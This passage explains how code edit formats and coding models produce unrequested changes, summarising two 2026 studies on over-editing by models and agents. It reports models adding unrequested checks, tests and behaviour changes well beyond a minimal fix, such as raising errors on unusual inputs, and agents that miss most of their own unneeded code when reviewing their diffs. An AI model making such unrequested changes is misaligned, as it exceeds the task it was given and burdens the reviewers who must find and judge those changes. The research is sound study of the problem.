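The edit format can affect the diff by affecting what the model changes. When a model rewrites a whole file, it can accidentally change any line. With a search-and-replace block, only the matched lines can change, provided the software finds the right place. This is a good reason to prefer targeted edits for long files.

But models also add things on purpose, and the format doesn't prevent that. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. For each working repair, they calculated

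excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version),

where d is the number of token edits between two versions, divided by the length of the longer one. In one case, a one-line change would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly extra checks that no test required. When three experienced developers compared pairs of repairs, they nearly always found the one with less excess easier to review.

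Rewriting a function doesn't force a model to change much of it. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and slightly more of the repairs worked. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, had more than four times the excess of Claude Opus 4.7.

Agents with targeted editing tools make unneeded changes too. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 successful fixes by 18 models in GitHub's command-line agent, which changes existing files through edit calls. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers did. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome but still has to read.

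To find unneeded code, the researchers undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the agents' blocks made no difference to the test results, compared with 14% of the developers'. Tests miss some necessary behaviour, though, and under a stricter check the developers had the smaller share of unneeded blocks. Most of the agents' unneeded blocks did change how the program behaved, for example by making it raise an error on unusual inputs, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as clutter.

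None of these studies has the same model make the same changes both by rewriting whole files and by targeted edits, so we can't tell from them how many unrequested changes the format itself causes. The diff would show those changes in either case. Agents aren't yet much help in removing them. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to check their own diffs, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.
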